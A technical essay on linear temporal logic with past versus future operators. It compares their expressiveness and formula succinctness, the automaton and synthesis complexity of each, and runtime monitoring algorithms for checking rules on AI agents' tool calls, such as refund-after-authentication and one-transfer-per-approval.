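*Temporal Logic with Forgettable Past* (Laroussinie, Markey and Schnoebelen, 2002) distinguishes *initial* equivalence (agreement at position 0 of every trace) from *global* equivalence (agreement at every position). Initial equivalence is enough for comparing whole specifications, since a specification has to hold at the start, but it doesn't justify replacing part of a larger formula.

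Their example is an alarm with a reset button. G(alarm → O problem) requires an earlier problem for every alarm. G(reset → G(alarm → O problem)) does not make the rule start afresh after each reset, because a problem from before the reset still justifies an alarm after it. Laroussinie and colleagues fix this with an extra operator, N ("from now on"), which discards the history. Replacing the inner formula with its future form also changes the meaning to the intended one. G(reset → (¬alarm W problem)) allows an alarm after a reset only if a new problem has occurred since that reset. It has the same shape as the revocation clause above.

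### What the general theorems say

The two translations are instances of a theorem that LTL with past and LTL without it are equally expressive under initial equivalence. Markey credits the theorem to Kamp (1968) and to Gabbay, Pnueli, Shelah and Stavi (1980) in *Temporal logic with forgettable past*, a set of slides on the same work.

The link between the two directions is first-order logic over positions, which has variables for positions and can compare them. The authentication rule in this notation is

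∀x (refund(x) → ∃y (y ≤ x ∧ auth(y))).

The first-order notation treats past and future alike, since y ≤ x means both that y is at or before x and that x is at or after y. Any temporal formula, past or future, can be translated into first-order logic by writing out the definitions of its operators. Translating back is harder. Forward-looking LTL can define every property that first-order logic can, as Cimatti and colleagues state for both infinite and finite traces, so every formula with past operators has a forward-looking counterpart. They also recall that, over finite traces, pure-past LTL has the same expressive power as LTLf when the past formula is evaluated at the last position and the future formula at the first.

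Gabbay's separation theorem gives another route, which stays within temporal logic. A formula is *separated* if it combines pure-past and pure-future formulas using only "and", "or" and "not", so that no past operator is inside a future one or the other way round. The theorem states that every formula of LTL with past is globally equivalent to a separated one. For the basic precondition rule, the separated formula is short:

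G(act → O pre) ≡ O pre ∨ (¬act W pre).

If the witness has already occurred, the rule holds from here on; otherwise, the action may not occur until the witness does. The right-hand side also explains the disagreement at position 2 of the refund session, where O auth is true and the future half is false.

Once a formula is separated, its past operators are easy to remove. At position 0, Y p is false, O p and H p both reduce to p, and p S q reduces to q. In the example, O pre becomes pre, which implies ¬act W pre, so only ¬act W pre is left. Separating a formula with deeper nesting can make it much longer.

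These theorems cover the order of events but not time windows. *Modeling Time in Computing* (2008), a survey, cites a result that metric temporal logic over real-valued time is strictly more expressive with past operators than without them. If a rule says that an approval expires after five minutes, these theorems therefore don't guarantee that an equivalent rule can be written with only future-time operators.

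Every safety property that LTL can define can be written as G α, where α is a pure-past formula. A finite trace is hopeless if no continuation of it satisfies the property. A sequence satisfies a safety property exactly when none of its finite prefixes is hopeless. If LTL can define the property, a first-order formula can define which finite traces are not hopeless, and so can a pure-past formula α evaluated at the last position. G α then requires that the trace never becomes hopeless.

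Forward-looking LTL has its own version of this result. According to Cimatti and colleagues, every safety property definable in LTL can be written with *next*, *weak next* and *release* as the only temporal operators and with negation applied only to atomic propositions. The formula q R p (*release*) requires p to hold up to and including the first position where q holds, or for ever if q never does. Since p W q is equivalent to q R (p ∨ q), the weak-until rules above also have this form. Chang, Manna and Pnueli published the result in 1992 with only a sketched proof, and some authors still presented the question as open in 2021.

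### A rule that points forward

"Every opened file must be closed" is written G(open → F close). This rule restricts what happens after the opening, so no past condition on *open* can enforce it. Suppose the agent opens a file in two sessions but closes it in only one. The two traces are identical up to the opening, so any past condition has the same value in both. The condition must either allow the session that breaks the rule or forbid the opening in the session that follows it.

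The rule can become a precondition on a different action, however. If the runtime records an event *done* when the agent asks to end the session, the rule is

G(done → (H ¬open ∨ (¬open S close))).

The agent may finish only if it has never opened the file, or has closed it and not opened it since. *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (2026) calls this combination of *since* and *historically* "weak since", by analogy with weak until. It recommends weak operators for behaviour that may be too short to contain the required event.

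| Trace | Verdict at *done* |
|---|---|
| lookup, done | allow |
| open, close, done | allow |
| open, done | deny |
| open, close, open, done | deny |
| open, open, close, done | allow |

The last row is correct if both openings are of the same file and one close is enough. If the openings are of different files, the formula needs variables to match each close to its file.

For a session that ends with *done*, the precondition holds exactly when the original obligation does. If the session never ends, the precondition is weaker. An agent that opens a file and then performs lookups forever satisfies it, because *done* never occurs, but violates G(open → F close) over the infinite trace. The precondition is also weaker when a session stops without a *done* event, for example because the process crashes or the customer closes the window. Even without such an interruption, the rule only prevents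 the agent from finishing before it closes the file. It can't make the agent close the file or limit how long the file stays open.

A deadline closes part of this gap. The runtime could add an event *overdue* when a file has been open for ten minutes, and the rule could then block every call other than the close:

G(call → (H ¬overdue ∨ (¬overdue S close))),

where *call* is true at any request except one to close the file. After the deadline, the agent can do nothing else until it closes the file. This is again a safety property. It replaces "eventually" with "within ten minutes, or no further work", which is probably what the owner of the rule wanted anyway.

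### Which direction people find easier

People who write specifications often claim that past operators help. Laroussinie and colleagues describe it as well known that combining past and future makes some specifications easier to write and more natural. Forge's documentation says that past operators make some constraints much easier to write, but under a heading that calls them rarely used. *A Variety of Request-Response Specifications* (2025), which studies rules about requests and the responses they must receive, uses past operators in some of its own formulas. These are expert judgements, and they apply to only some specifications.

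Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues (2021), in *Expressiveness of Extended Bounded Response LTL*, give an example that favours the future. In the formula p₁ R (p₂ R p₃), p₃ must hold until p₁ has occurred and p₂ has occurred at the same time or later. Their equivalent in the form G α is

G(H p₃ ∨ O(p₂ ∧ O p₁ ∧ H p₃)),

which they reasonably call more intricate. But it isn't the simplest past form. Suppose p₁ is an authentication, p₂ an approval and p₃ the condition that the session is read-only. The property is then a precondition on leaving read-only mode:

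G(¬readonly → Y O(approve ∧ O auth)).

This is also equivalent to the original, and I think most readers would find it at least as clear as the nested releases. How they compare depends heavily on which past formula the author happens to find.

Markey's slides express "accepted only after submission" in a past form, ¬F(accepted ∧ Y H ¬submit), and a future form, ¬(¬submit U accepted). The slides present the two as initially equivalent, but they differ on a trace that begins with an acceptance. The past form allows that trace because Y H ¬submit is false at position 0, while the future form correctly rejects it. Replacing Y with weak previous would fix the past form.

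*Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic* (Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 2019) makes the opposite mistake. It gives ¬activity₂ U activity₁ as a correct translation of "activity 2 must not happen unless activity 1 has already happened". The *until* is strong, so the formula rejects a trace in which neither activity happens, although the sentence allows it.

User studies show that people often confuse strong and weak until. *Little Tricky Logic* covers four rounds of surveys, three with students and one with 29 researchers who had used LTL before. On questions about whether a trace satisfies a formula, 29 answers in the second round showed this confusion, as did two from the researchers and nine in the final round of 11 students. Participants made more errors when writing formulas from English sentences than when translating formulas into English. In the second round, 47%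 of the formulas they wrote were wrong, compared with 23% of their translations. The rates were 28% and 15% for the researchers, and 47% and 24% in the final round.

The most common writing error in the study was leaving out "always" (G), which matters more for the past form. Without its outer G, G(refund → O auth) checks only the first event, while the future form, ¬refund W auth, needs no outer G. Each form is therefore prone to one of the study's frequent errors, and the results give no reason to prefer either.

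The later surveys by Greenman and colleagues collected over 3,000 responses about finite and infinite traces. Even at a research symposium on finite-trace logics, about a third of the formulas participants wrote were wrong. In one frequent mistake, 14 people asked to write "Red is on exactly once" gave F(red ∧ X G ¬red), which forbids red after that position but not before it. Adding ¬Y O red next to *red* would fix this. The surveys didn't test whether people who know past operators would remember to add it.

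Czepa and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which 215 students wrote compliance rules in LTL, in an event-processing language or in ready-made patterns such as "a precedes b". The patterns gave the most correct results overall. The "precedes" pattern expresses a precondition, so the result supports giving rule writers a template for such rules. It doesn't show which temporal operators should define the template.

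None of these studies gave participants a past operator, and no published study seems to have done so. The claim that past forms are easier therefore rests on experience and examples. It is plausible for precondition rules, because the past form puts the guarded action before its condition, as in "refund only if the customer has authenticated". The advantage is clearest when something can cancel the witness, because the future form must then include the restriction twice.

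Rule authors can also choose a formula without relying on anyone's reading of it. In *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) tested choosing between candidate formulas by having a person accept or reject traces on which they differ. Participants with essentially no knowledge of LTL classified a median of 8 to 13 traces, with three to nine candidates to choose from. The candidates used only future operators, but participants saw only the traces, so the same procedure should work for past-time rules.

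## How formula size compares between past-time and future-time logic

Translating the revocation rule from past to future operators nearly doubled its length. For some other properties, the shortest future-time formula is exponentially longer than the past-time one, and for others the past-time formula is longer. The proofs show what kind of property causes these differences, and so whether someone writing rules for an agent is likely to encounter such a property.

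### What "exponentially more succinct" means

Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2025), in *Succinctness issues for LTLf and safety and cosafety fragments of LTL*, give the definition. A logic A can be exponentially more succinct than a logic B if there is a family of properties P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on that meets two conditions:

- For every n, A has a formula for Pₙ of size O(n), which means at most a fixed multiple of n.
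- For every n, *every* formula of B for Pₙ has size 2^Ω(n), which means at least 2^(cn) for some fixed c > 0.

The second condition covers all equivalent formulas, so showing that one translation produces large formulas does not prove that the condition holds. One family of formulas is enough to meet the definition, so A can be exponentially more succinct than B on one family while B is exponentially more succinct than A on another.

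The size of a formula is the number of symbols in it, leaving out brackets, so G(refund → O auth) has size 5. A repeated part counts each time it occurs. The lower bound from Laroussinie and colleagues, given below, also applies to the number of distinct subformulas, so the gap would remain even if each repeated part were stored only once.

### A short past formula with no short future equivalent

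The proof that LTL with past can be exponentially more succinct than LTL appeared in Laroussinie and colleagues' 2002 paper, which calls it the first direct proof of such a gap. Later papers credit the result to Markey (2003), in *Temporal Logic with Past is Exponentially More Succinct*. It concerns this property, called Rₙ:

*Every position that agrees with the first position on p₁, …, pₙ also agrees with it on p₀.*

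Suppose n = 2 and the trace begins with p₁ true, p₂ false and p₀ true. Then p₀ must be true at every later position where p₁ is true and p₂ is false. At positions with other values of p₁ and p₂, p₀ can have either value.

Since O(*first* ∧ p) means that p held at position 0, a past-time formula for the property is

G([(p₁ ↔ O(*first* ∧ p₁)) ∧ … ∧ (pₙ ↔ O(*first* ∧ pₙ))] → (p₀ ↔ O(*first* ∧ p₀))).

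Each additional proposition adds one more conjunct of fixed length, so this formula, ψₙ, has size O(n). It doesn't even need *since*.

The lower bound for future-time formulas takes four steps:

1. Let φₙ be any future-time formula that is true at position 0 of exactly the traces with property Rₙ.
2. Put G in front of it. The truth of φₙ at position k depends only on the positions from k onwards, and φₙ treats k as the first of them. G φₙ therefore requires Rₙ of every suffix of the trace. This amounts to a stronger property, R′ₙ: *any two positions that agree on p₁, …, pₙ also agree on p₀.*
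3. Every automaton that recognises R′ₙ has at least 2^(2ⁿ) states.
4. Every temporal formula of size m has an equivalent automaton with at most 2^(cm) states, for some constant c. Since G φₙ has size |φₙ| + 1, it follows that c(|φₙ| + 1) ≥ 2ⁿ, so |φₙ| ≥ 2ⁿ/c − 1.

An automaton here is a machine with finitely many states that reads a trace one position at a time. It may be nondeterministic, meaning it can have several possible next states. It accepts a finite trace if at least one sequence of choices ends in an accepting state.

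Etessami, Vardi and Wilke (2002) proved step 3 in *First-Order Logic with Two Variables and Unary Temporal Logic*. There are 2ⁿ combinations of values for p₁, …, pₙ. For each set K of these combinations, w_K is the sequence that lists all 2ⁿ combinations in the same fixed order, with p₀ false at those in K and true at the rest. This gives 2^(2ⁿ) different sequences.

The trace w_K w_K has property R′ₙ because each combination occurs twice with the same value of p₀. If K and L are different sets, w_K w_L doesn't have the property, because some combination occurs once with p₀ true and once with p₀ false. If an automaton accepted both w_K w_K and w_L w_L and was in the same state halfway through each, it could read w_K, reach that state and continue as it did for the second w_L, so it would wrongly accept w_K w_L. The automaton therefore needs a different halfway state for each set, which means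 at least 256 states for n = 3 and more than four billion for n = 5. The same argument works on infinite traces if the second half repeats forever.

The G in step 2 is essential because Rₙ itself has a fairly small automaton. That automaton only stores the n + 1 values from the first position and compares later positions with them, which takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 2 states, or 18 for n = 3. Counting its states would therefore give no useful bound on φₙ.

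Etessami and colleagues compared temporal logic with first-order logic. In first-order logic, R′ₙ has a formula of size O(n) with two variables, one for each position being compared. A temporal formula has no variables for positions. Past operators in effect let it refer to one fixed position, position 0, which is enough for Rₙ but not for R′ₙ.

Rₙ can be written as a future-time formula with a separate clause for each combination of values at the first position. For n = 1, the formula has four clauses, one of which is (p₁ ∧ p₀) → G(p₁ → p₀). In general, it has 2ⁿ⁺¹ clauses of size O(n), so the lower bound is close to the best possible.

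### Why G moves the starting point of a future formula only

The step that adds G would fail for the past form ψₙ. For n = 1, the trace below has property R₁ but not R′₁, because positions 1 and 2 agree on p₁ but disagree on p₀.

| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | T | F | F |
| p₀ | T | T | F |
| ψ₁ (past form) | T | T | T |
| φ₁ (future form) | T | F | T |

At position 1, φ₁ compares position 2 with position 1 and is false. ψ₁ still compares everything with position 0, because *first* is true only there. G φ₁ is therefore false on this trace, while G ψ₁ is true. In general, G ψₙ is equivalent to ψₙ at position 0, so adding G doesn't turn ψₙ into a formula for R′ₙ. No formula of size O(n) can express R′ₙ, because the automaton bound also applies to formulas with past operators.

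Laroussinie and colleagues' operator N discards the history, so a past formula under it does start afresh. If φ has only future operators, N φ is equivalent to φ, which is why G alone was enough in the proof. In ψₙ, N makes *first* refer to the new starting point, so G N ψₙ expresses R′ₙ and has size O(n). A single use of N therefore gives LTL with past a further exponential gain in succinctness.

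This extra brevity makes formulas harder to analyse. For LTL, with or without past operators, deciding whether any trace satisfies a formula is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial memory. Adding N makes the problem EXPSPACE-complete, so an algorithm needs exponential memory in the worst case. The same increase applies to checking a finite-state system against a formula.

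### Finite traces: each direction can be exponentially shorter

An agent's session is finite, so the relevant comparison is between LTLf, whose formulas are evaluated at the first position, and pure-past LTL, whose formulas are evaluated at the last. *LTL over Finite Words Can Be Exponentially More Succinct Than Pure-Past LTL* (Artale, Geatti and colleagues, 2023) shows that each logic can express some properties with exponentially shorter formulas than the other.

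They start with a property Aₙ: *some later position agrees with the first on all of p₀, …, pₙ.* A pure-past formula for it is

O(Y *true* ∧ (p₀ ↔ O(*first* ∧ p₀)) ∧ … ∧ (pₙ ↔ O(*first* ∧ pₙ))).

The Y *true* excludes the first position, which always agrees with itself. The paper's formula instead has a *previous* before each inner *once*, so it is wrongly true on a one-position trace where every pᵢ is false.

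The proof of the lower bound begins like Markey's. If LTLf had a short formula for Aₙ, putting F in front would give a short formula for Bₙ, the property that *some two positions agree on all of p₀, …, pₙ*. The paper then claims that every nondeterministic automaton for Bₙ needs doubly exponentially many states, and the 2025 article repeats the claim. The claim is false, because an automaton with only 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 2 states can guess which position will have a match later, store that position's combination of values for p₀, …, pₙ, and accept when the combination recurs. The error is in the last step of the proof, which shows only that a set and its complement lead to different states but counts the sets as if every two of them did.

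The theorem still holds, because the argument works for the negation of Bₙ. Negating a formula adds one symbol, so a short formula for Bₙ would also give a short one for "no two positions agree". For each set S of combinations, there is a trace that lists S in its first part and the remaining combinations in its second, so no combination repeats. For two different sets, swapping the second parts produces a repeat in at least one of the new traces. The automaton must therefore be in a different state after each first part, which requires at least 2^(2ⁿ⁺¹) states.

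Markey's own property would also have worked, with H in place of the outer G so that the formula can be evaluated at the last position. Artale and colleagues considered this route but thought it first required a new proof of the automaton bound for finite traces. Etessami and colleagues state that their results hold for finite traces with minor changes, and the traces w_K w_K above are already finite.

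Reversing traces gives the result in the other direction. In a pure-past formula, we can replace Y with X, S with U, and the operators defined from them with their future counterparts. The new formula has the same size, and it is true at the first position of a trace exactly when the old one is true at the last position of the reversed trace. The reverse of Aₙ is *some earlier position agrees with the last on all of p₀, …, pₙ.* Reversing the pure-past formula for Aₙ gives an LTLf formula of size O(n) for this property. A short pure-past formula for the same property would reverse to a short LTLf formula for Aₙ, which is impossible.

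A statement that compares an earlier position with the present one is hard to express with past operators. Once an operator such as O has moved the evaluation back to the earlier position, a pure-past formula can't return to the present to check the values there. A future-time formula that starts at the beginning can make the comparison, because it can refer to the last position, which is the present, from any point.

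### Safety properties

Like a precondition rule, ψₙ has the form G α, where α is a pure-past formula. Artale and colleagues' 2025 article compares this form with Safety-LTL, the equally expressive future-time fragment in which *next* and *release* are the only temporal operators and are never negated. Every Safety-LTL formula is an LTL formula, so Markey's lower bound also applies to Safety-LTL, and G α can be exponentially more succinct. The article writes the property with ↔ between the two agreements, but Markey's bound is for the version with →. Negating the formulas in both forms gives the corresponding result for co-safety properties, whose satisfaction can always be confirmed from some finite trace.

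It was still unknown in 2025 whether Safety-LTL can also be exponentially more succinct than G α. The reversal argument doesn't settle the question, because reversing a trace turns G α, which looks back from each position, into a formula that looks forward from each position and so isn't in Safety-LTL.

The gap is a conjecture. The example, stated for co-safety properties, is F((p₁ U q₁) ∧ … ∧ (pₙ U qₙ)), which has size O(n). The equivalent given in the form F α, where α is pure-past, lists every order in which q₁, …, qₙ can occur. There are n! orders, and the conjecture is that no equivalent formula of this form is shorter than n!.

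More is known about the fragments without two-argument operators. Future-time safety formulas with only *next* and *always* express exactly the same properties as formulas G α in which α uses only *previous*, *weak previous* and *historically*. Each fragment can express some properties exponentially more succinctly than the other. "At most one modification" can be expressed in these fragments, but "refund only after authentication" cannot, because its future-time form needs *weak until*.

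### Formula size is not automaton size

A short formula can require a large automaton, which matters when an algorithm needs a *deterministic* automaton, one with exactly one next state for each state and input. Aminof and colleagues recall that a pure-past formula of size m has an equivalent deterministic automaton with 2^O(m) states. For LTLf, the standard construction gives a doubly exponential number. De Giacomo, Li and colleagues (2025) restate these bounds in *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives*, which deals with decisions whose outcomes are uncertain.

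A deterministic automaton for a past-time formula needs at most one state for each combination of truth values of the subformulas, because the past is already fixed when the automaton reads an event. For a future-time formula, a nondeterministic automaton can guess which subformulas will turn out to be true and check the guesses as it reads on. There are exponentially many combinations of guesses. A deterministic automaton can't guess, so it must track the set of combinations that are still possible, and there are doubly exponentially many such sets.

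The next table compares both sizes for "agrees with the first" and its reverse, now with n propositions.

| Property | Pure-past formula | LTLf formula | Deterministic automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some later position agrees with the first | O(n) | 2^Ω(n) | 2ⁿ + 2 states |
| Some earlier position agrees with the last | 2^Ω(n) | O(n) | at least 2^(2ⁿ) states |

The automaton for the property in the top row stores only the first combination, while the one for the bottom row has to record every combination that has occurred. If two traces contain different sets of combinations, adding a combination found in only one of the sets to the end of both traces makes the property true for one and false for the other. The automaton must therefore be in different states after the two original traces. With n = 3, the top-row automaton has 10 states and the bottom-row automaton has at least 256.

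This also gives a more direct proof that the reversed property has no short pure-past formula. A pure-past formula of size m would yield a deterministic automaton with 2^O(m) states, so m must be at least proportional to 2ⁿ.

Large automata also make general translation inefficient. The best method known to Artale and colleagues for turning LTLf into pure-past LTL builds a nondeterministic automaton, makes it deterministic and derives a past formula from a decomposition of the deterministic automaton. Each stage can cause exponential growth, so the upper bound is triply exponential, while the lower bound is only singly exponential. In 2026, *An optimal pastification algorithm for LTL[X, F] and LTL[X,G]*, by Artale, Geatti and colleagues, closed this gap for formulas whose only temporal operators are *next* and *eventually*, or *next* and *always*. Their algorithm takes singly exponential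 time, which is optimal for these fragments, and they implemented it in the reasoning tool BLACK.

### The consequence for synthesis

Synthesis is the problem of constructing a strategy for a player who controls some of the propositions, so that a formula holds however the environment sets the others. For example, a developer might ask whether an agent has a strategy for completing a return without breaking the shop's rules, however the customer behaves. Checking a tool call against a recorded trace doesn't involve synthesis.

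Aminof and colleagues study synthesis for PPLTL+, a logic built from pure-past formulas. A basic PPLTL+ statement requires that a pure-past formula hold on every prefix of an infinite trace, on some prefix, on infinitely many prefixes or on all but finitely many. "And", "or" and "not" can combine these statements. A precondition rule is a statement of the first kind, because it must hold on every prefix. PPLTL+ has the same expressive power as LTL.

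The synthesis algorithm for PPLTL+ builds a deterministic automaton for each pure-past formula, combines the automata into one, and solves a game on it between the agent and its environment. Solving the game takes time polynomial in the size of the combined automaton and exponential in the number of component formulas. Each automaton is at most exponential in the size of its formula, so synthesis takes at most exponential time. The problem is EXPTIME-complete, which means that every algorithm for it needs exponential time in the worst case. Synthesis for LTL is 2EXPTIME-complete, so it needs doubly exponential time in the worst case.

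LTL must be exponentially more succinct than PPLTL+ for some properties. Otherwise, translating LTL formulas into PPLTL+ would make LTL synthesis faster than its complexity lower bound allows. But LTL formulas are not always shorter, so their length doesn't fully explain why PPLTL+ synthesis is faster. PPLTL+ can express the property Rₙ exponentially more succinctly than LTL can, and the faster synthesis algorithm applies to that short formula.

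The choice of logic can therefore affect synthesis time through both the length of the formula and the complexity of the algorithm, as Artale and colleagues explain for finite traces. For Aₙ, the pure-past formula has linear size and its synthesis takes singly exponential time. An LTLf formula for Aₙ is exponentially long, so the doubly exponential LTLf algorithm takes triply exponential time in total. For the reverse of Aₙ, synthesis takes doubly exponential time in either logic, because the LTLf formula is short but the pure-past formula is long enough to offset its faster algorithm.

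### Whether rules for agents have this gap

For most rules in the catalogue, the past-time and future-time forms do not differ greatly in size. Aminof and colleagues point out that the sizes of the two forms are linearly related in their planning examples, which include action effects and goals with safety conditions. Counting symbols gives a similar result for common precondition rules if *weak until* counts as one operator.

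| Rule | Past form | Future form |
|---|---|---|
| Refund only after authentication | 5 | 4 |
| Transfer only if nobody has revoked the approval since | 7 | 12 |
| One transfer per approval | 8 | 15 |

The increase comes from writing the restriction twice, so the formula grows by at most a constant factor, even if long propositional formulas replace the event names. A policy with fifty such rules is fifty times as long as one rule in either form. "At most k modifications" also translates without getting longer, by replacing each Y O with X F.

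Markey's property suggests looking at rules that compare the present with the start of a session. Suppose a deployment agent works with n yes-or-no settings, p₁, …, pₙ, and may act only if they all have the values they had at the start. The past form has size O(n):

G(act → [(p₁ ↔ O(*first* ∧ p₁)) ∧ … ∧ (pₙ ↔ O(*first* ∧ pₙ))]).

The future form is also linear. Requiring all the settings to match is the same as having a separate rule for each setting, and the rule for pᵢ is

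(pᵢ → G(act → pᵢ)) ∧ (¬pᵢ → G(act → ¬pᵢ)).

So a reference to the start of the session does not by itself cause exponential growth.

The opposite rule does. Suppose the agent may rerun a failed deployment only if it has changed something: *after the first step, act only if at least one of the n settings differs from its value at the start.* The past form is still linear:

G((act ∧ Y *true*) → ¬[(p₁ ↔ O(*first* ∧ p₁)) ∧ … ∧ (pₙ ↔ O(*first* ∧ pₙ))]).

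This rule doesn't split by setting, because a change in any one setting is enough. The lower bound below comes from applying Markey's method to this rule and is not taken from a published paper.

Let φₙ be a future-time formula for the rule. Then G φₙ applies the rule from every starting position, so each action must have settings that differ from those at *every* earlier position. In other words, the agent may act only with a combination that hasn't occurred before. (The words "after the first step" matter here. Without them, every position would be a starting position at which the agent may not act, and G φₙ would simply forbid the action.)

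To count the states this requires, we can build a trace for each set S of the 2ⁿ combinations. The first part of the trace lists the combinations in S without an action, and the second part lists the others with an action at each. Every combination is new when it occurs, so the trace is allowed. If S and T are different sets, some combination is in one but not the other, say in S but not T. The first part of S's trace followed by the second part of T's contains that combination twice, the second time with an action, which breaks the rule. An automaton for G φₙ must therefore reach a different state after each of the 2^(2ⁿ) first parts. As in Markey's proof, the size of φₙ must be at least proportional to 2ⁿ.

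With n = 3 there are eight combinations, written 000 to 111, and 256 sets of them. Let S be {000, 001} and T be {000, 010}. The first half of S's trace is 000, 001. The second half of T's trace is 001, 011, 100, 101, 110, 111, with an action at each position. The joined trace has an action at the second 001, which breaks the rule. Every other pair of sets conflicts in the same way, so the automaton has at least 256 states.

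The exponential future form has one clause, v → ¬X F(act ∧ v), for each combination v of setting values. Three settings need a manageable eight clauses, but twenty need 1,048,576. The past form needs only twenty comparisons for twenty settings. If an engine accepts only future operators, the runtime can save the initial settings and supply one proposition, *changed*, that is true whenever the current settings differ from them. The rule is then short in both past-time and future-time logic, but its correctness depends on code outside the formula.

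Another possible source of growth is a rule that accepts any one of several revocable approvals. With aᵢ for manager i's approval and rᵢ for its revocation, the past form is G(act → [(¬r₁ S a₁) ∨ … ∨ (¬rₙ S aₙ)]). Its future form has to identify when the last valid approval lapses. For two managers, one of the clauses is

G(r₁ → [(r₂ → (¬act W (a₁ ∨ a₂))) W a₁]).

This covers the case in which manager 1 revokes first and manager 2 revokes before manager 1 approves again. The obvious translation needs a similar clause for each order of revocation, which means two clauses for two managers, six for three and 24 for four. A violation of this rule has nearly the same shape as the property in Artale and colleagues' conjecture, read backwards. This similarity makes the growth plausible but doesn't prove it, so a shorter future-time formula may exist.

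Some rules need exponentially long propositional formulas, whether written with past operators, future operators or both. Consider "transfer only to an account that the agent has looked up", with each account number encoded in n yes-or-no propositions. For any set of accounts, a trace can look up exactly those accounts and then make a transfer to each. If two traces use different sets, swapping their transfers produces at least one trace that sends money to an account the agent has not looked up. An automaton therefore needs a separate state for each of the 2^(2ⁿ) sets, so any propositional formula for the rule has a size at least proportional to 2ⁿ. An eight-digit account number takes 27 propositions, so 2ⁿ is about 134 million. The first-order rule ∀x. G(transfer(x) → O lookup(x)) avoids this growth, and so does its future form, ∀x. (¬transfer(x) W lookup(x)).

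## Computing the verdict as each event arrives

A monitor is a program that reads events in order and computes whether a formula holds at each one. For a past-time formula, it can do this by combining the current event with a few truth values stored from the previous position. It therefore doesn't need to search the whole trace again at each event, which would take longer as the session went on.

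### Looking one step back

As Havelund and Roşu showed in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (2002), the value of a past operator depends only on the current position and the one before it:

- O p = p ∨ Y O p
- H p = p ∧ ¬Y¬H p
- p S q = q ∨ (p ∧ Y(p S q))

The third line follows from the definition of *since*. Suppose p S q holds because q held at position j and p has held at every position after j. If j is the present position, q holds now. If j is earlier, p holds now, and p S q was already true at the previous position because of the same j. In the second line, ¬Y¬ is the weak previous operator, which is true at position 0, so H p is equivalent to p there.

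Havelund and Roşu also print a recurrence for weak since (*since* or *historically*), but it mistakenly uses the previous value of strong since instead of weak since. On a two-event trace where p always holds and q never does, the printed recurrence evaluates to false at the second event, although weak since is true there.

### The algorithm

The monitor numbers the subformulas so that each one comes after its own parts. At every event, it evaluates them in that order, so the parts of a subformula already have values when the monitor reaches it.

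```
number the subformulas f1 … fm, each after its own parts
set old(1) … old(m) to false
start ← true
for each event e:
    for j = 1 to m:
        if fj is atomic:      now(j) ← whether fj is true at e
        if fj = ¬fa:          now(j) ← not now(a)
        if fj = fa ∧ fb:      now(j) ← now(a) and now(b)
        if fj = fa ∨ fb:      now(j) ← now(a) or now(b)
        if fj = Y fa:         now(j) ← old(a)
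        if fj = O fa:         now(j) ← now(a) or old(j)
        if fj = H fa:         now(j) ← now(a) and (start or old(j))
        if fj = fa S fb:      now(j) ← now(b) or (now(a) and old(j))
    output now(m)
    copy now to old
    start ← false
```

For a precondition rule G α, the monitor runs this on α, and every *false* in the output is a violation.

All the stored values start as false, which gives *previous*, *once* and *since* their correct values at the first event. *Historically* needs the extra *start* flag because initializing its stored value to true would give the right value for H p but the wrong one for Y H p, which must be false at position 0.

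Havelund and Roşu's version treats the first event differently, in two ways that need changing for an agent's session. Their program reports violations only from the second event onwards, so it would miss an unapproved transfer that opens the session. They also define "previous p" at the first event as p itself, because they wanted to attach monitors to programs that were already running, and their best guess about the unseen past was that nothing had changed. But an agent's session has a real beginning. Under their definition, a modification at position 0 would make G(modify → ¬Y O modify) false, even though no modification came before it.

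The algorithm takes at most m simple steps per event, so its total time is proportional to the length of the trace times the size of the formula. The two arrays and the flag take 2m + 1 bits, however long the trace becomes. Most of these bits are unnecessary, because the monitor only has to keep a value if some operator will read it at the next event. Havelund and Roşu reduce the storage to one bit per temporal operator, which cuts the stored values in their example from nine to three. They expected evaluating the atomic propositions to take more computation than the logic. This is likely true for agents too, since deciding whether *auth* is true can involve parsing a tool's result.

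### One transfer per approval, event by event

The rule that each approval authorizes one transfer is G(transfer → Y(¬transfer S approve)). The formula inside G has six distinct subformulas. The table shows their values on a log of six events, assuming that every transfer went ahead.

| Event | approve | transfer | ¬transfer | ¬transfer S approve | Y(¬transfer S approve) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
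| 0: approve | T | F | T | T | F | T |
| 1: lookup | F | F | T | T | T | T |
| 2: transfer | F | T | F | F | T | T |
| 3: transfer | F | T | F | F | F | F |
| 4: approve | T | F | T | T | F | T |
| 5: transfer | F | T | F | F | T | T |

The *previous* column repeats the *since* column one event later. The *since* value is still true at event 1, so the transfer at event 2 complies with the rule. That transfer makes the *since* value false, so the transfer at event 3 violates the rule.

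Both temporal operators read the same old value, so this monitor only needs to keep one bit between events. The bit means "there is an unused approval". At each event, the monitor first checks a transfer against the old bit and then updates it:

*unused* ← approve or (*unused* and not transfer).

A programmer might otherwise have written this kind of flag by hand. Fifty such rules need fifty bits and, without simplification, 300 updates per event.

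The verdict at event 5 is true again because the monitor checks each transfer separately. The monitor can instead evaluate H(transfer → Y(¬transfer S approve)), which stays false after the first violation but requires storing one more bit.

### When the verdict is not yet known

The recurrences for future operators are similar but refer to the next position, as in F p = p ∨ X F p. A monitor must therefore fill in the same kind of table from the last event backwards. Roşu and Havelund give this algorithm in *Rewriting-based Techniques for Runtime Verification*, and it is as fast as the one for past formulas. However, it needs the complete trace, so it can audit a finished session but can't give a verdict on a call while the session is still running.

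A monitor that reads a future-time formula forwards sometimes can't give a verdict yet. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore use three values. After a finite trace, the verdict is:

- *true* if every infinite continuation satisfies the formula;
- *false* if no infinite continuation satisfies it;
- *not yet known* otherwise.

The next table applies this to the obligation to close files. Its last row, included for comparison, is a past-time formula for the condition the agent had to meet before ending a session.

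| Formula | lookup | open | lookup | close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F close | not yet known | not yet known | not yet known | true |
| G(open → F close) | not yet known | not yet known | not yet known | not yet known |
| H ¬open ∨ (¬open S close) | true | false | false | true |

The obligation in the second row never gets a definite verdict during the session, because the agent could still close every file it opens or leave one open forever. The past formula only tests whether any file is still open, which can be determined at every event.

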